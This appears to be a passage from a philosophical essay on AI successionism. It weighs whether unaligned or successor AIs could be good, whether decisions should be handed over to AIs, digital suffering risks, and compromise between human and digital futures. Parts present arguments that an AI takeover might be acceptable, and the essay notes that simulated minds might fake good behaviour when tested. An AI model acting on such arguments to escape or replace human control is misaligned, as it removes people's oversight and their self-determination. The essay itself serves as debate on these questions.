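Small risks to individual values could add up quickly. Suppose a good future depends on ten separate values, and each has a 90 per cent chance of surviving in our successors. If the chances are independent, the chance that all ten survive is about 35 per cent. With 20 values, it is about 12 per cent. But the chances may not be independent, since a process that passes on sympathy might well pass on friendship too.

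The examples also rest on the assumption that more than pleasure matters. A hedonist would be delighted with the first mind if the experience it replayed was blissful enough, and might not object to the second. She would consider only the third a disaster. Far fewer things therefore have to go right for her to consider the future good than for Yudkowsky to, although a successor that didn't care about experience at all would still probably create nothing she values.

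Humans go on wanting new things even when novelty serves no further purpose, and Yudkowsky thinks this is an accident of our evolution that other minds needn't share. One objection is that boredom is useful, so any intelligent agent would develop it. A machine that never tried anything new would be bad at science and at building spaceships. Yudkowsky replies that usefulness only supports a limited kind of curiosity. For example, a machine that tests paperclip designs has reason to keep testing while a better design is likely to save more metal than the search uses up. After that, it has reason to make the best design it has found over and over.

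Some people also hope that a superintelligence would discover what is truly valuable and change its goals. Yudkowsky answers that a paperclip maximiser chooses whatever leads to the most paperclips, so it wouldn't rewrite its goals, because that would lead to fewer. People who believe in objective moral truths can accept this, because a machine might know those truths and not care about them. People who think moral knowledge necessarily motivates whoever has it would disagree, but relying on their view would make the whole future depend on a disputed theory of motivation.

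### Whether human values would be any safer

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined these ideas in a 2024 series of essays on otherness and control. He begins with Timothy Treadwell, who spent summers among Alaskan grizzly bears and considered them friends until a bear killed him. Carlsmith admires gentleness towards minds unlike our own, but the story is also a warning against assuming that they will be gentle in return.

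He also argues that if value is fragile, this would be a problem for humans too. If slightly wrong goals, pursued with enough power, lead to a worthless future, then other people's goals might lead to one as well, since they might also be slightly wrong. Two friends who agree about most things today could disagree completely after a thousand years of reflection and changes to their minds. If one of them then controlled the universe, the other might see little of value in it.

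If value is fragile, someone could conclude that she can trust only herself with the future, and she would have to worry even about her own future self. It is more appealing to doubt that value is so fragile, or to avoid giving any one set of goals complete control. Carlsmith stresses tolerance, respect for boundaries and cooperation between people who want different things. A future in which no single mind controls everything might turn out well despite many mistaken values.

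His argument implies that having humans in charge isn't enough to show that a future will be good. But it doesn't make humans and paperclip maximisers equally risky. Nearly all humans share some concern for friendship, pleasure and pain, which makes a completely worthless result less likely with humans in charge.

### Aligned AIs and good successors

The AI researcher Paul Christiano asked in a 2018 essay when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its human operators want, and a good successor if we would be happy to see it get what it wants for itself. An AI could therefore be a good successor without being aligned, just as a grown daughter can live well without trying to do what her parents want.

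Christiano also separates being a good successor from being a moral patient, a being whose interests count. A tiger's pain matters, for example, but that doesn't make tigers good successors. According to *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, Christiano considers the relation between the two subtle. If he is right, showing that AIs have feelings would give us reason to treat them well, but it wouldn't settle whether to let them take over.

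He tests the idea with a method of building AI that he admits is implausible:

1. Run a simulation of Earth and restart it until evolution produces a civilisation.
2. Stop when the civilisation is slightly less mature than ours.
3. Show its people the real world and hand it over to them.

These people would have no human ancestors, but they might have families, arts and moral disagreements like ours. Christiano suggests that we could first test whether their civilisation would take the same chance on others if it were in our place. He finds the golden rule compelling here, since we would want a powerful civilisation to be generous to us.

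Readers pointed out that such tests would be hard to trust, because the simulated people might notice the simulation and fake good behaviour. Another reader thought that if we would be glad to hand the universe over to them, their values must already overlap with ours in the ways that matter. In that case, Christiano's unaligned good successor is unaligned only in a technical sense. This argument also supports Yudkowsky's position, since a civilisation that evolved under conditions like ours is a much more promising candidate than a mind with arbitrary goals.

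Christiano still prefers an aligned AI to an unaligned good successor. One reason to agree is that people who kept control could study possible successors for a thousand years and then hand over the universe, but they probably couldn't take it back if they handed it over too early.

### Barnett's defence of unaligned AI

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett (2024) argues that a total utilitarian has no clear reason to prefer aligned AIs. Utilitarianism gives no special weight to human preferences. If AIs have preferences or experiences that count, a utilitarian cares how well their lives go, and whether they want what we want doesn't matter in itself. Unlike an asteroid strike, an AI takeover would leave behind a civilisation of AIs rather than an empty universe.

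Christiano thinks people view an AI civilisation too favourably because they imagine AIs as our children. He says it would be just as accurate to compare AIs to corporations, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising its version of profit.

Barnett replies that even odd goals can come with conscious satisfaction. To him, a person's desire for a luxury watch seems no more worthy than an AI's desire for a paperclip, but someone who gets the watch may still be pleased. He also expects unaligned AIs to have goals that are less alien than people imagine, because their developers will train them largely on human writing, and they would pick up human concepts of what is valuable. He admits, though, that an AI could understand those concepts without sharing human preferences.

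Barnett doubts that alignment would make consciousness more common, because consciousness doesn't seem to be rare. Octopuses and humans are probably both conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a very simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in each line, it may arise naturally in sophisticated minds. This is some evidence about animals but much weaker evidence about computers, because octopuses and humans both have neurons and living bodies.

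Barnett thinks any advantage humans have over AIs in creating happy minds on purpose would be small, since few people are total utilitarians and most spend their money on themselves and their families. He suggests that humans most often create other conscious beings to use them, as they do with farm animals. People also prefer to keep nature as it is, while AIs without that preference might build data centres full of conscious minds on protected land.

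But a small number of deliberate altruists could make a large difference. Suppose a civilisation has 100 units of resources. Each produces 1 unit of welfare as a by-product of ordinary activity, or 1,000 if someone uses it to create the best lives possible. If humans devoted 1 per cent of their resources to this and AIs devoted none, the human future would contain 1,000 + 99 = 1,099 units of welfare and the AI future 100. If AIs devoted 2 per cent, theirs would contain 2,098. The comparison depends almost entirely on whether humans or AIs would produce more deliberate altruism. Barnett expects AIs to have picked up some moral concern from humans, but he gives no strong reason to expect them to have as much as humans do, and he concludes only that the matter is uncertain.

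Christiano made a related point when discussing his essay. Even if an object that an AI wants to exist happens to be conscious and have valuable experiences, he doubts that this would produce much value, because nobody is optimising for value. This fits Moorhouse and MacAskill's expectation that the best uses of resources are far better than almost all others.

Barnett finds alignment much more clearly valuable on two other views. If the goal is to benefit people alive now, aligned AIs would protect them and could improve their lives enormously. If the goal is to preserve the human species, aligned AIs would probably do that too, because people want to survive. Barnett rejects the second view as speciesist. He points out that it could favour delaying a cure for ageing by a century to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, even though billions of people would die as a result.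 Someone could still value the species without giving it that much weight.

### Welfare, aims or descent

People may disagree about successors because some care about how well the successors' lives go, others about what the successors want and do, and others about whether they come from us. The table compares four invented successors to separate these concerns.

| Successors | Good lives | Aims we could admire | Descended from us |
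|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads and the minds they raise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contented paperclip makers | Yes | No | Only as our creations |
| Unfeeling scientists | No, if welfare needs experience | Partly | Only as our creations |
| Kind aliens | Yes | Yes | No |

If the uploads, paperclip makers and aliens all have the same total welfare, someone who cares only about welfare should be indifferent between them. If she prefers the aliens to the paperclip makers, she thinks aims matter too. If she prefers the uploads to the aliens, she gives some weight to descent, as Panickssery does. Yudkowsky's remarks about alien civilisations suggest that he values descent mainly because it is the most likely way for good aims to survive.

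The comparison with children seems persuasive partly because children usually have all three. A paperclip maximiser would also be our creation, but it would have inherited very little from us. Sutton could reply that it is still wrong to control a mind merely because it disagrees with us. That might be a good reason not to enslave an existing AI, but it doesn't settle which kind of AI to create. Parents can't tell whether their child will be a murderer, but they have never had to make that kind of design choice.

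Even someone who cares only about welfare has good reason to care about a civilisation's aims, because they will largely determine what it builds. How much the aims matter to her depends on whether she compares the result with a human-scale future or with the best that was possible. Suppose contented paperclip makers used only a billionth of the 2 × 10²¹ stars within reach to support minds. That would still be two trillion stars. If each supported as much welfare as common-sense utopia, the total view would value this civilisation two trillion times as much as that utopia, provided the minds could actually feel happiness. But the civilisation would have achieved only a billionth of what it could have.

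Many people will see that as a reason to reject the total view, not to welcome the paperclip makers.

### Keeping humans but handing over decisions

Our successors' aims could also decide the future if humans survived but left the important decisions to AIs. An essay from Forethought recommends handing off to philosophically reflective AIs, arguing that they would be more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly and less likely to make terrible moral mistakes. In response to the worry that this would disenfranchise people, it argues that far more beings would be disenfranchised without a handoff.

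This idea became the subject of a public dispute in November 2026, when Mills (2026) reported on it for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, the report claimed that some Anthropic employees associated with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, believe humans will and should safely hand over authority. Anthropic disputed this account. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to "surrender human free will".

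*Being Against Handoverism*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the full statement in which Amodei compares rule by AI with autocracy. He doubts the age-old claim that autocrats make better decisions than democracies, but says that even if it were true, we should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He distinguishes rule by AI from letting AI complete particular tasks, such as designing a cancer drug.

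His argument has the advantage of not assuming that AIs are bad judges. A person could believe that an AI would choose a better future and still deny that it had the right to choose. But thezvi doubts that humans could keep control of superintelligent AIs, and says every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building them. Some people building AI seem to feel similarly helpless. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes a lab employee who said that rule by an AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he couldn't see any other once superintelligence arrived. His resignation doesn't support the claim that a future chosen by an AI would be better.

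### Motives and truth

Many critics of successionism focus more on why people believe it than on whether it is true. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) begins with the observation that thinking about AI progress and its risks distresses people. He expects cultural evolution to produce ideologies that relieve this distress by presenting humanity's replacement by AI as desirable, heroic or inevitable. For example, an engineer who fears that her work might end humanity could feel much better if she came to see that outcome as a triumph.

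If Kulveit is right, successionism would spread among AI developers whether or not it was true, so its popularity there is very weak evidence for it. Its opponents have a motive too, since most people want their own kind to survive. Explaining why people hold either view doesn't refute it, so the reasonable response is to look more carefully at the arguments on both sides.

Other critics emphasise who holds the view. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, by Émile Torres, distinguishes successionists from philosophical pessimists and radical environmentalists, who want creatures like us to disappear without successors. Torres considers successionism more dangerous and says it is fairly widespread in Silicon Valley, including among some very powerful people. The Nation asks who would own the computers that digital minds ran on, and predicts that billionaires would keep uploading for themselves.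 These are good reasons to watch what such people do and to limit their power, even if a universe of flourishing digital minds would be the best possible future, because a few rich people's successors might be quite unlike those minds.

Ćirković is right to object to equating transhumanism with antihumanism. Someone can want her grandchildren to live for a thousand years without wanting anyone to disappear, but critics sometimes treat every hope for posthumans as hostility to humans.

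Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls for "a new humanism" to stop the successionists from winning. It opens with Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, saying he wants AI to be a tool for human flourishing. That is an attractive aim for machines that feel nothing, but if some digital minds could have lives as good as ours, calling them tools would need a defence, and a humanism that ignored their interests would be open to Shulman and Bostrom's comparison with racial supremacy.

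The LessWrong essay *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* makes a criticism that does concern truth. According to a commenter, it argues against maximising a formal definition of value, such as entropy, complexity or intelligence. The commenter agrees, and says we should be extremely sceptical of any calculation that assigns the most value to a uniform cloud of gas or a giant table of random numbers. This is a strong objection to accepting any successor that scores highly enough on such a measure.

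But the commenter points out that successionists needn't maximise anything. Someone might want to replace every human with a copy of Claude 3 Opus, a language model from 2024. The commenter calls this crazy because the copies couldn't keep themselves running. The commenter can, however, imagine people one day proposing something similar because they admire a later model's compassion and intelligence. Those people would have to be right about the model's character and about whether it had any experiences.

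## Mass suffering and other ways such a future could go wrong

Even successors with admirable aims could create minds that suffer, either because they were careless or because the suffering was useful to them. Premise 6 requires that this not happen on a large scale. But most of the nine possible paths to superhuman welfare for digital minds could also lead to superhuman misery.

A computer can copy a mind in agony as easily as a happy one. If engineers overlook a fault that makes one design miserable, every copy inherits it, so a single mistake could make trillions of minds miserable. Someone who stole an upload's file could run her as often as he liked, and she could not escape or call for help. On a fast enough computer, a digital prisoner could live through a thousand years of solitary confinement in one calendar year. If Mogensen's doubts about felt time are right, this would be less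 bad than it seems, and fast pleasures would be less good.

Designers could also build digital minds without the limits on human pain. People in extreme pain may faint, and severe injuries often kill, but software could keep a digital mind awake and alive. *Digital Suffering* (Saad, 2023) introduces a paper by Saad and Adam Bradley on preventing such outcomes. They see little reason to think that the kinds of suffering we know are among the worst possible, and they imagine a "disutility monster", a short-lived digital system whose suffering matters more than all the other suffering in the world. As with superhuman pleasure, we can't rule this out, but nobody has shown that it is possible.

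An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* acknowledges that whether digital minds could suffer is controversial. Someone who doubts that computers can feel should doubt digital bliss as much as digital suffering, so this doubt lowers the stakes without favouring either side.

### How much suffering would cancel the good

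Suppose a civilisation uses a fraction f of its resources in ways that produce suffering and the rest in ways that produce happiness, and the suffering from each unit of resources counts k times as much as the happiness from each unit. The net value is then proportional to (1 − f) − kf, which is positive only if f is less than 1/(1 + k).

| k | Share of resources at which suffering cancels happiness |
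|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.99% |

The value of k depends on physical facts and moral judgement. If hardware can make suffering ten times as intense as happiness, and a person thinks suffering matters ten times as much as equally intense happiness, then k is 100. Shulman guessed that optimised hardware would produce pleasure and pain equally efficiently, which makes k equal to 1 for someone who gives them equal weight. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives bads about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods, after allowing for uncertainty about which moral view is right. With those weights and equally efficient hardware, the threshold would be between 9.1 and 20 per cent.

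Near the threshold, a small change in the share of resources that produce suffering can turn a very good future into a very bad one. Suppose k is 10 and a civilisation has a billion times the resources of a common-sense utopia that contains one unit of happiness. If 9 per cent of its resources produce suffering, its total is ten million units, but at 10 per cent the total is minus 100 million.

The same formula applies to probabilities. Suppose the future will be either wholly happy or wholly miserable, and let f be the probability that it will be miserable. Someone for whom k is 100 would prefer this future to an empty universe only if they were more than 99 per cent sure it would be happy.

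An optimist can argue that f will be small because many people want happiness for its own sake and hardly anyone wants suffering that way. But people do sometimes want revenge, and a powerful group might threaten to create suffering to extort concessions. Suffering can also be a large by-product of something else that people want, as it is in chicken farming.

### The case for giving suffering priority

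Gloor (2016), in *The case for suffering-focused ethics*, defines suffering-focused views as those that give primary or particular importance to preventing suffering, though most of them also value other things. He bases the case on four intuitions. One, familiar from the debate about the creation asymmetry, is that making existing people happy matters more than creating new happy people. The others are that nothing can make up for suffering as bad as torture, that happiness is fundamentally the absence of suffering, and that values other than preventing suffering have diminishing returns. Someone with this last intuition might think that the billionth happy planet adds very little, but that the billionth torture victim matters as much as the first.

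In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) imagines a future with 10³² people, of whom 99.999999 per cent have extremely happy lives. The other 10²⁴ have lives full of extreme suffering, which is more than 100 trillion victims for every person alive today. Vinding thinks that anyone willing to create this future would face a "problem of evil 2.0", a new version of the theologians' question of why a benevolent God would allow so much suffering on Earth.

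Vinding supports his view with a smaller case. Few of us would accept a hundred dollars if it meant that a stranger would be tortured for an hour. Yet we are much less troubled by keeping a hundred dollars that could have prevented an hour of torture, although the outcomes are practically the same. He attributes this difference to omission bias, the tendency to excuse harms that we merely allow, and concludes that we underestimate how important it is to reduce extreme suffering. He says a person can think happiness is wonderful and still deny that it justifies increasing the total amount of extreme suffering.

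In *Omelas and Space Colonization*, Tomasik compares a settled universe to Ursula Le Guin's fictional city of Omelas, where everyone else's happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. He thinks the comparison is too favorable to space settlement, which he expects to produce more suffering relative to happiness than Omelas contains.

### The classical utilitarian's reply

Classical utilitarians give equal weight to equal amounts of happiness and suffering. Vinding's future has about 100 million happy people for every victim, so classical utilitarians will think it enormously good unless one victim's misery outweighs the happiness of all 100 million. They can also agree with Vinding about the hundred dollars, because that much money usually buys far less happiness than an hour of torture destroys.

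She can add that we often accept small risks of agony for modest benefits. Someone who drives across town to see a friend might burn to death in a crash, and people have children knowing that a child could be born with a terrible illness. The chance that a human life will be full of extreme suffering is surely greater than one in 100 million. So anyone who rejects Vinding's future because of its ratio of happy people to victims seems committed to rejecting human history too, as well as common-sense utopia unless it had almost entirely eliminated such lives.

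Vinding could answer that the driver takes a risk for her own benefit, while the victims he describes get nothing in return for their suffering. The utilitarian might ask us to imagine not knowing which of the 10³² people we would be. Each of us would then have a one in 100 million risk of being a victim and would otherwise be almost certain of happiness, and many would accept that risk. But the actual victims never agreed to it, and knowing that they were unlucky would not comfort them. The two sides probably disagree mainly about how far one person's happiness can compensate for another's suffering.

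The absolute view, on which no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering, has a further problem with a long series of pains, from torture down to a stubbed toe, in which each is barely milder than the one before. If enough happiness can outweigh the stubbed toe but never the torture, then at some point a barely noticeable difference makes a pain impossible to outweigh. The view also implies that an empty universe would be better than a common-sense utopia with one torture victim.

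When Vinding was a classical utilitarian, he dismissed cases in which torture produces greater happiness by saying that they would never arise in practice. He now calls this reply a cop-out, partly because utilitarians might often have to prioritize creating future happiness over preventing future torment. Someone who is moved by this but can't accept the absolute view could choose a high value of k instead. At k = 1,000, for example, the larger future is good only if less than about 0.1 per cent of its resources produce suffering.

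### Misery that nobody intends

Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevented. He leaves happiness out of this estimate, so a classical utilitarian could accept it and still favour settlement. His main reason is that life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilisation that used most of that energy could run vastly more minds, so total suffering would rise unless suffering was exceedingly rare among them. He thinks this would probably hold even if the settlers rescued every suffering animal on other planets, an idea Pearce calls "cosmic rescue missions".

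Much of this suffering could come from useful work. Scientists might simulate evolution on many planets, including countless animals that die painfully soon after birth. Military planners might simulate battles in enough detail for the soldiers to feel their wounds. Tomasik also worries about "suffering subroutines", learning programs inside a larger AI that work enough like the brain's pain system to feel pain. Even a paperclip maximiser might create them, because it would need some kind of scientists, miners and factory robots. His 70 per cent estimate is a personal judgement, but the argument about energy gives some reason to expect more suffering in a larger future, even if its inhabitants are fairly humane.

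Ownership is another danger. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a society that treats digital beings like any other software, so their owners can do what they like with them. If a company found that fear made its digital workers more careful, it would have a commercial reason to keep them afraid. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that such a society might be making a grave moral error even if its digital workers were content. It may be wrong to own a being with moral status. Shutting down minds after each task would also cause death on an enormous scale, which would be a further harm if death is bad in itself.

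### What competition could remove

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson describes an economy of brain emulations, or "ems". Whenever an em can earn more than it costs to run, someone can profit by running another copy, so the number of copies grows until wages barely cover hardware and energy. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a small number of unusually productive people, and to spend most of their waking lives working. Many would exist only briefly. An em with too much to do could make a copy for one task, and the copy would end or retire to a much slower speed when it finished.

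Hanson thinks most ems would find their lives worth living. An em would never have to go hungry, and it could live in a virtual palace for almost nothing. Employers would also have some reason to copy people who liked their jobs. But they would choose ems for their output, and if slightly anxious ems did more work than contented ones, employers would make more copies of the anxious ones. An em on subsistence wages would also find it hard to refuse bad conditions, since it would need the income to keep running.

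Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) considers how prolonged competition might change digital minds. He suggests that people may have evolved to put so much effort into art, humour and play partly because these display intelligence and health. Digital minds might be able to prove their abilities more easily, for instance by letting others inspect them. Fun would then use time and resources without any competitive benefit, and minds that did nothing but work would outcompete the rest. Alternatively, uploads might replace parts of their own minds with more efficient standard modules until nothing conscious was left, though the economy could keep growing. Someone who cared only about preventing suffering might consider this one of the better outcomes, since nobody would be left to suffer.

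Bostrom thinks that preventing this would require what he calls a singleton, a single authority strong enough to control how minds evolve. Societies already restrain competition with minimum wages and bans on child labour, and a limit on copying could similarly keep wages up. But someone would have to enforce the limit across interstellar distances, and an authority with that much power could impose bad values as easily as good ones. Tomasik also mentions Caspar Oesterheld's worry that competition with aliens could push even a singleton to build powerful successors before it could check that they shared its goals.

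Without such an authority, settlers might also fight. Vinding cites Daniel Deudney and Émile Torres, who argue that civilisations spread through space would probably be continually at war, because each would have reason to fear that the others would destroy it.

### Spoiled by a single star

Some people think there is a fairly low limit on how good a future can be, so a common-sense utopia could achieve most of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill show that such views can be extremely sensitive to suffering when they add up goods and bads separately and limit each total before combining them.

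For example, if x utopias' worth of goods has a value of x/(x + 1), and the same amount of bads has the opposite value, then no future can score above 1, and a single common-sense utopia with no bads scores 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a civilisation spread over 10²² stars, five times the earlier estimate of 2 × 10²¹ stars within reach. If every star but one has a utopia's worth of goods, and the last has one utopia's worth of bads, the goods score almost 1 and the bads score −0.5, so the total is just under 0.5.

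So if even one part in 10²² of its resources goes to bads, the civilisation achieves less than half the possible value. MacAskill makes this calculation in *Better Futures* and compares the share to global wealth of $400 trillion, of which one part in 10²² would be about four millionths of a cent. With ten bad stars instead of one, the total in the illustration drops to 0.09. If suffering counts for more than happiness, or if there is no limit to how bad a future can be, an even smaller share of bads causes the same loss.

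Views of this kind favour small futures. Suppose 1 per cent of resources goes to bads. A civilisation around one star would still score about 0.49 in the illustration, but one spread over all 10²² stars would score almost zero, because its bads would fill the equivalent of 10²⁰ stars. That preference is hard to accept, since a person born into either civilisation would have the same prospects.

The alternative is to subtract bads from goods first and apply the limit to the result. Then a few bads in a vast good future do almost no harm. But suppose that N galaxies of goods exactly balance one galaxy of bads. A future with a million galaxies of bads and N million galaxies of goods would be no better than extinction, yet adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would give it most of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it strange that so small a change could matter so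 much. They add that if badness has no limit, or only a very distant one, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a much larger chance of a near-best one, so the view may favour extinction.

### Preventing digital suffering

Saad and Bradley propose a strategy called Access Monitor Prevent:

1. Create an advanced digital mind only if we have a way of knowing what it experiences.
2. Monitor its functional states, meaning the states defined by what they do in the system.
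3. Stop it from entering states that indicate suffering.

A mind passes the test in the first step if it would be possible in principle to turn a normally functioning human into that mind gradually, without changing how the parts work together. Each change can replace at most a tenth of the system.

They trust the test because of the "dancing qualia" argument, a relative of Chalmers's fading qualia argument. Suppose a silicon copy of a brain saw green where the original saw red. Somewhere in the series, a small replacement would have to change one experience into the other. Engineers could then switch between the two versions, and the subject's view of an apple would keep flipping between red and green while he insisted that nothing had changed. Saad and Bradley find this so implausible that they conclude the copy must have experiences like the original's.

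If silicon minds feel nothing, the precautions would be unnecessary but harmless. It would be dangerous if their feelings differed from those of humans, for example if they felt pain in states that humans enjoy, because the monitoring would miss that pain.

The test fits brain emulations well but would exclude many other designs. Hedonium would fail because no human mind works like a circuit that only feels pleasure. Posthumans with new kinds of emotion might fail too. A civilisation that applied the test strictly would therefore give up many of the welfare gains that make the larger future attractive. Saad and Bradley acknowledge that some forbidden minds might be better at solving problems and less prone to suffering than emulations, and they explore ways to relax the test. They also admit that the whole world may never adopt their strategy, though they think it could reduce the risk wherever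 people adopted it.

MacAskill suspects that working to make good futures better is generally more important than working against s-risks, though he is far from certain. He expects people to create bad things less often than they miss opportunities to create good ones. He also thinks it is hard to find reliable ways to reduce s-risks, and says this has led many who worry about them to call themselves "clueless". These are reasons to prioritize other work now, and they don't imply that the risk is small.

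### The human-scale future has its own victims

Comparing the worst digital futures with common-sense utopia would be unfair, because common-sense utopia by definition has very little suffering among animals and non-biological beings. In today's human-centred world, tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year. Moorhouse and MacAskill think their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being. For this reason alone, they say, the world may be no better overall than it was centuries ago. For example, if there are three farmed animals for every person, the animals' misery outweighs human happiness if each animal's misery counts for more than a third as much as the average person's happiness.

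People in a human-centred future might also use digital minds as servants. If each of a hundred billion people owned a thousand of them, there would be 10¹⁴ servants, about as many digital minds as Newberry thinks Earth alone could support. Because they would so outnumber humans, whether the future was good would depend mostly on how their lives went. Keeping humans in charge would prevent mass digital suffering only if people treated these minds well or agreed not to create them.

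Staying around one star limits how much suffering there could be, which is an advantage for anyone who gives suffering extra weight or dislikes large gambles. But it also limits happiness, so on the total view with k = 1, it is an advantage only if the larger future would probably contain more suffering than happiness.

If humans didn't settle the rest of the universe, aliens might. Tomasik considers a case in which human settlers would cause half as much suffering as aliens would. Someone who wanted only to minimise suffering should then want humans to settle space if the chance of aliens doing so otherwise is above 50 per cent. If there is also an even chance that human values would stop guiding the process, and the result would be as bad as alien settlement, the threshold rises to 75 per cent. Tomasik thinks it would be hard to be that confident that aliens would come. He also allows that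 humans might cause more suffering than aliens, because they would be more likely to simulate minds like their own, and those minds would be more likely to be able to suffer.

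## Sharing the future and deciding under moral uncertainty

The choice between a human future and a digital one is much less stark if neither side has to get everything. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the resources within reach:

- Policy A gives humans 100 per cent.
- Policy B gives super-beneficiaries 100 per cent.
- Policy C gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent.

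On the total view, C is about 99.99 per cent as good as B, because it gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent of the resources. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that C may also be more than 90 per cent as good as A from an ordinary human point of view, because digital minds would make the world so rich that even a tiny share would far exceed everything people own today. If there are 20 billion galaxies to divide, the remaining 0.01 per cent is two million galaxies, or about 2 × 10¹⁷ stars, while common-sense utopia needs only one star.

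They don't derive the 90 per cent figure, and it depends on how quickly extra resources stop mattering to people. If one utopia achieves half the possible value and further gains level off, C is almost exactly as good as A. If value grows with the logarithm of the number of stars, counting a single star as zero, C achieves about 81 per cent. For someone who wants as many human beings as possible, it achieves only 0.01 per cent. Few people want that, so the estimate is believable for most of us.

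Compromise also looks better than fighting. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that, if each side regards defeat as worthless, supporters of digital minds should fight for everything only when their chance of winning is above 99.99 per cent, and supporters of humanity only when theirs is above 90 per cent. The two sides can't both have chances that high, though each might overestimate its own. Shulman and Bostrom add that a consensus policy should limit the creation of superhumanly miserable minds, even if this leaves humans somewhat worse off, since humanity can thrive without such minds and many moral views condemn such misery.

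### Hedonium outside a protected region

Pearce describes a similar compromise, in which posthumans keep a protected region and the rest of the universe becomes utilitronium. He admits that it is theoretically inelegant but thinks it could work in practice. A classical utilitarian would get nearly all the pleasure she wanted, and the inhabitants of the protected region would lose nothing they cared about.

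Pearce offers these terms to classical utilitarians, but on his website, HedWeb, he describes himself as a negative utilitarian, someone whose only fundamental aim is to reduce suffering. He says this view wouldn't oblige a superintelligence to destroy a blissful civilisation to make room for utilitronium. In an interview with Ludwig Raal on HedWeb, he denies that ordinary digital computers can be conscious, because he thinks they can't bind information into a unified mind, so his utilitronium would need some other physical basis.

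The compromise works less well for someone who wants rich posthuman lives throughout the universe. If she measures the value of a life by multiplying its pleasure by its knowledge and friendship, the utilitronium is worth nothing to her, and she gets only the protected region. Policy C could serve her much better, because its super-beneficiaries might have friends and projects. But under Policy C, a hedonist who thinks hedonium produces far more pleasure would lose most of what he wanted. Setting aside a small human share is easier than dividing the rest between people who all want as much as possible.

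### Moral trade

People with different values might reach a division through moral trade. Ord's *Moral Trade* defines this as an exchange after which both parties feel that the world is better or that they have better met their moral obligations. In an example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so he starts recycling and she stops littering.

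Trade could also lead to a division of space like the one proposed for Mandy and Gavin. If most people would be satisfied with common-sense utopia, they could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to a minority who accept the total view. Each group would get almost everything it wanted, even though the minority began with little power. Groups could also trade because they value different places, want resources at different times, or have different attitudes to risk.

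Sometimes the same resources can satisfy two groups. If hedonists want bliss and others want wisdom, they could create beings who have both. Suppose these beings are 80 per cent as blissful and 80 per cent as wise as possible for the resources they use. Each group then gets 80 per cent of what it wanted, instead of the 50 per cent it would get if the groups divided the resources equally.

MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's value because of arguments about trade and moral agreement. According to Forethought, he once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survived, was below 1 per cent of what it could be. He now puts it between 5 and 10 per cent.

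### When trade fails

Trade helps much less when two groups value resources in direct proportion to their quantity but want to use them differently. Forethought imagines that Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods. Although their values are similar, either might find it easier to trade with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Hedonists and people who want as much posthuman achievement as possible could have the same problem. Unless they can find a form of life that scores highly on both measures, each additional galaxy for one group is a loss for the other.

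Such conflicts may become more common as people get richer. Once someone has all the comfort and security she wants, her remaining desires may be ones that can use unlimited resources. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with nearly linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand is altruistic, altruists would make up only 1 per cent of that group. The rest might want galaxies for monuments to themselves, and even the altruists may disagree about what is good.

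Threats could do more damage than failed trades. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to torture vast numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Bob loses if he gives in, or if he refuses and she carries out the threat. Someone who gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness would see no net value in a future that used 9.1 per cent of its resources to carry out such threats. Forethought adds that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. It isn't clear that all the parties would agree to a law against extortion, or that the law would last.

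Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that on certain environmentalist and suffering-focused views, the only good outcome might be to keep most of the accessible universe as a permanent nature preserve. Someone who fears suffering might still accept settlement if the settlers could guarantee that almost nobody would suffer, which might require only a small sacrifice from them. But someone who values untouched galaxies for their own sake loses something whenever anyone settles one. The settlers can leave especially beautiful regions alone if those are what she mainly cares about, but if she cares about all regions equally, dividing the universe in half gives each side only half of what it wants.

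Even when a good bargain exists, people may never get the chance to make it. If only a few people hold power, some moral views will have nobody to bargain for them. A majority could also ban something it considers worthless but a minority considers essential, such as hedonium.

### Keeping the agreement

Policy C might look fair to everyone at first but collapse later, because digital minds could greatly outnumber the humans whose share they were supposed to respect. With ten billion humans and the 10¹⁴ digital minds that Newberry thinks Earth could support, equal voting would give humans about 0.01 per cent of the votes. The digital majority could then change the tax system or abolish human property. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that if something about human values is distinctively important, giving digital minds full voting rights could destroy nearly everything of value.

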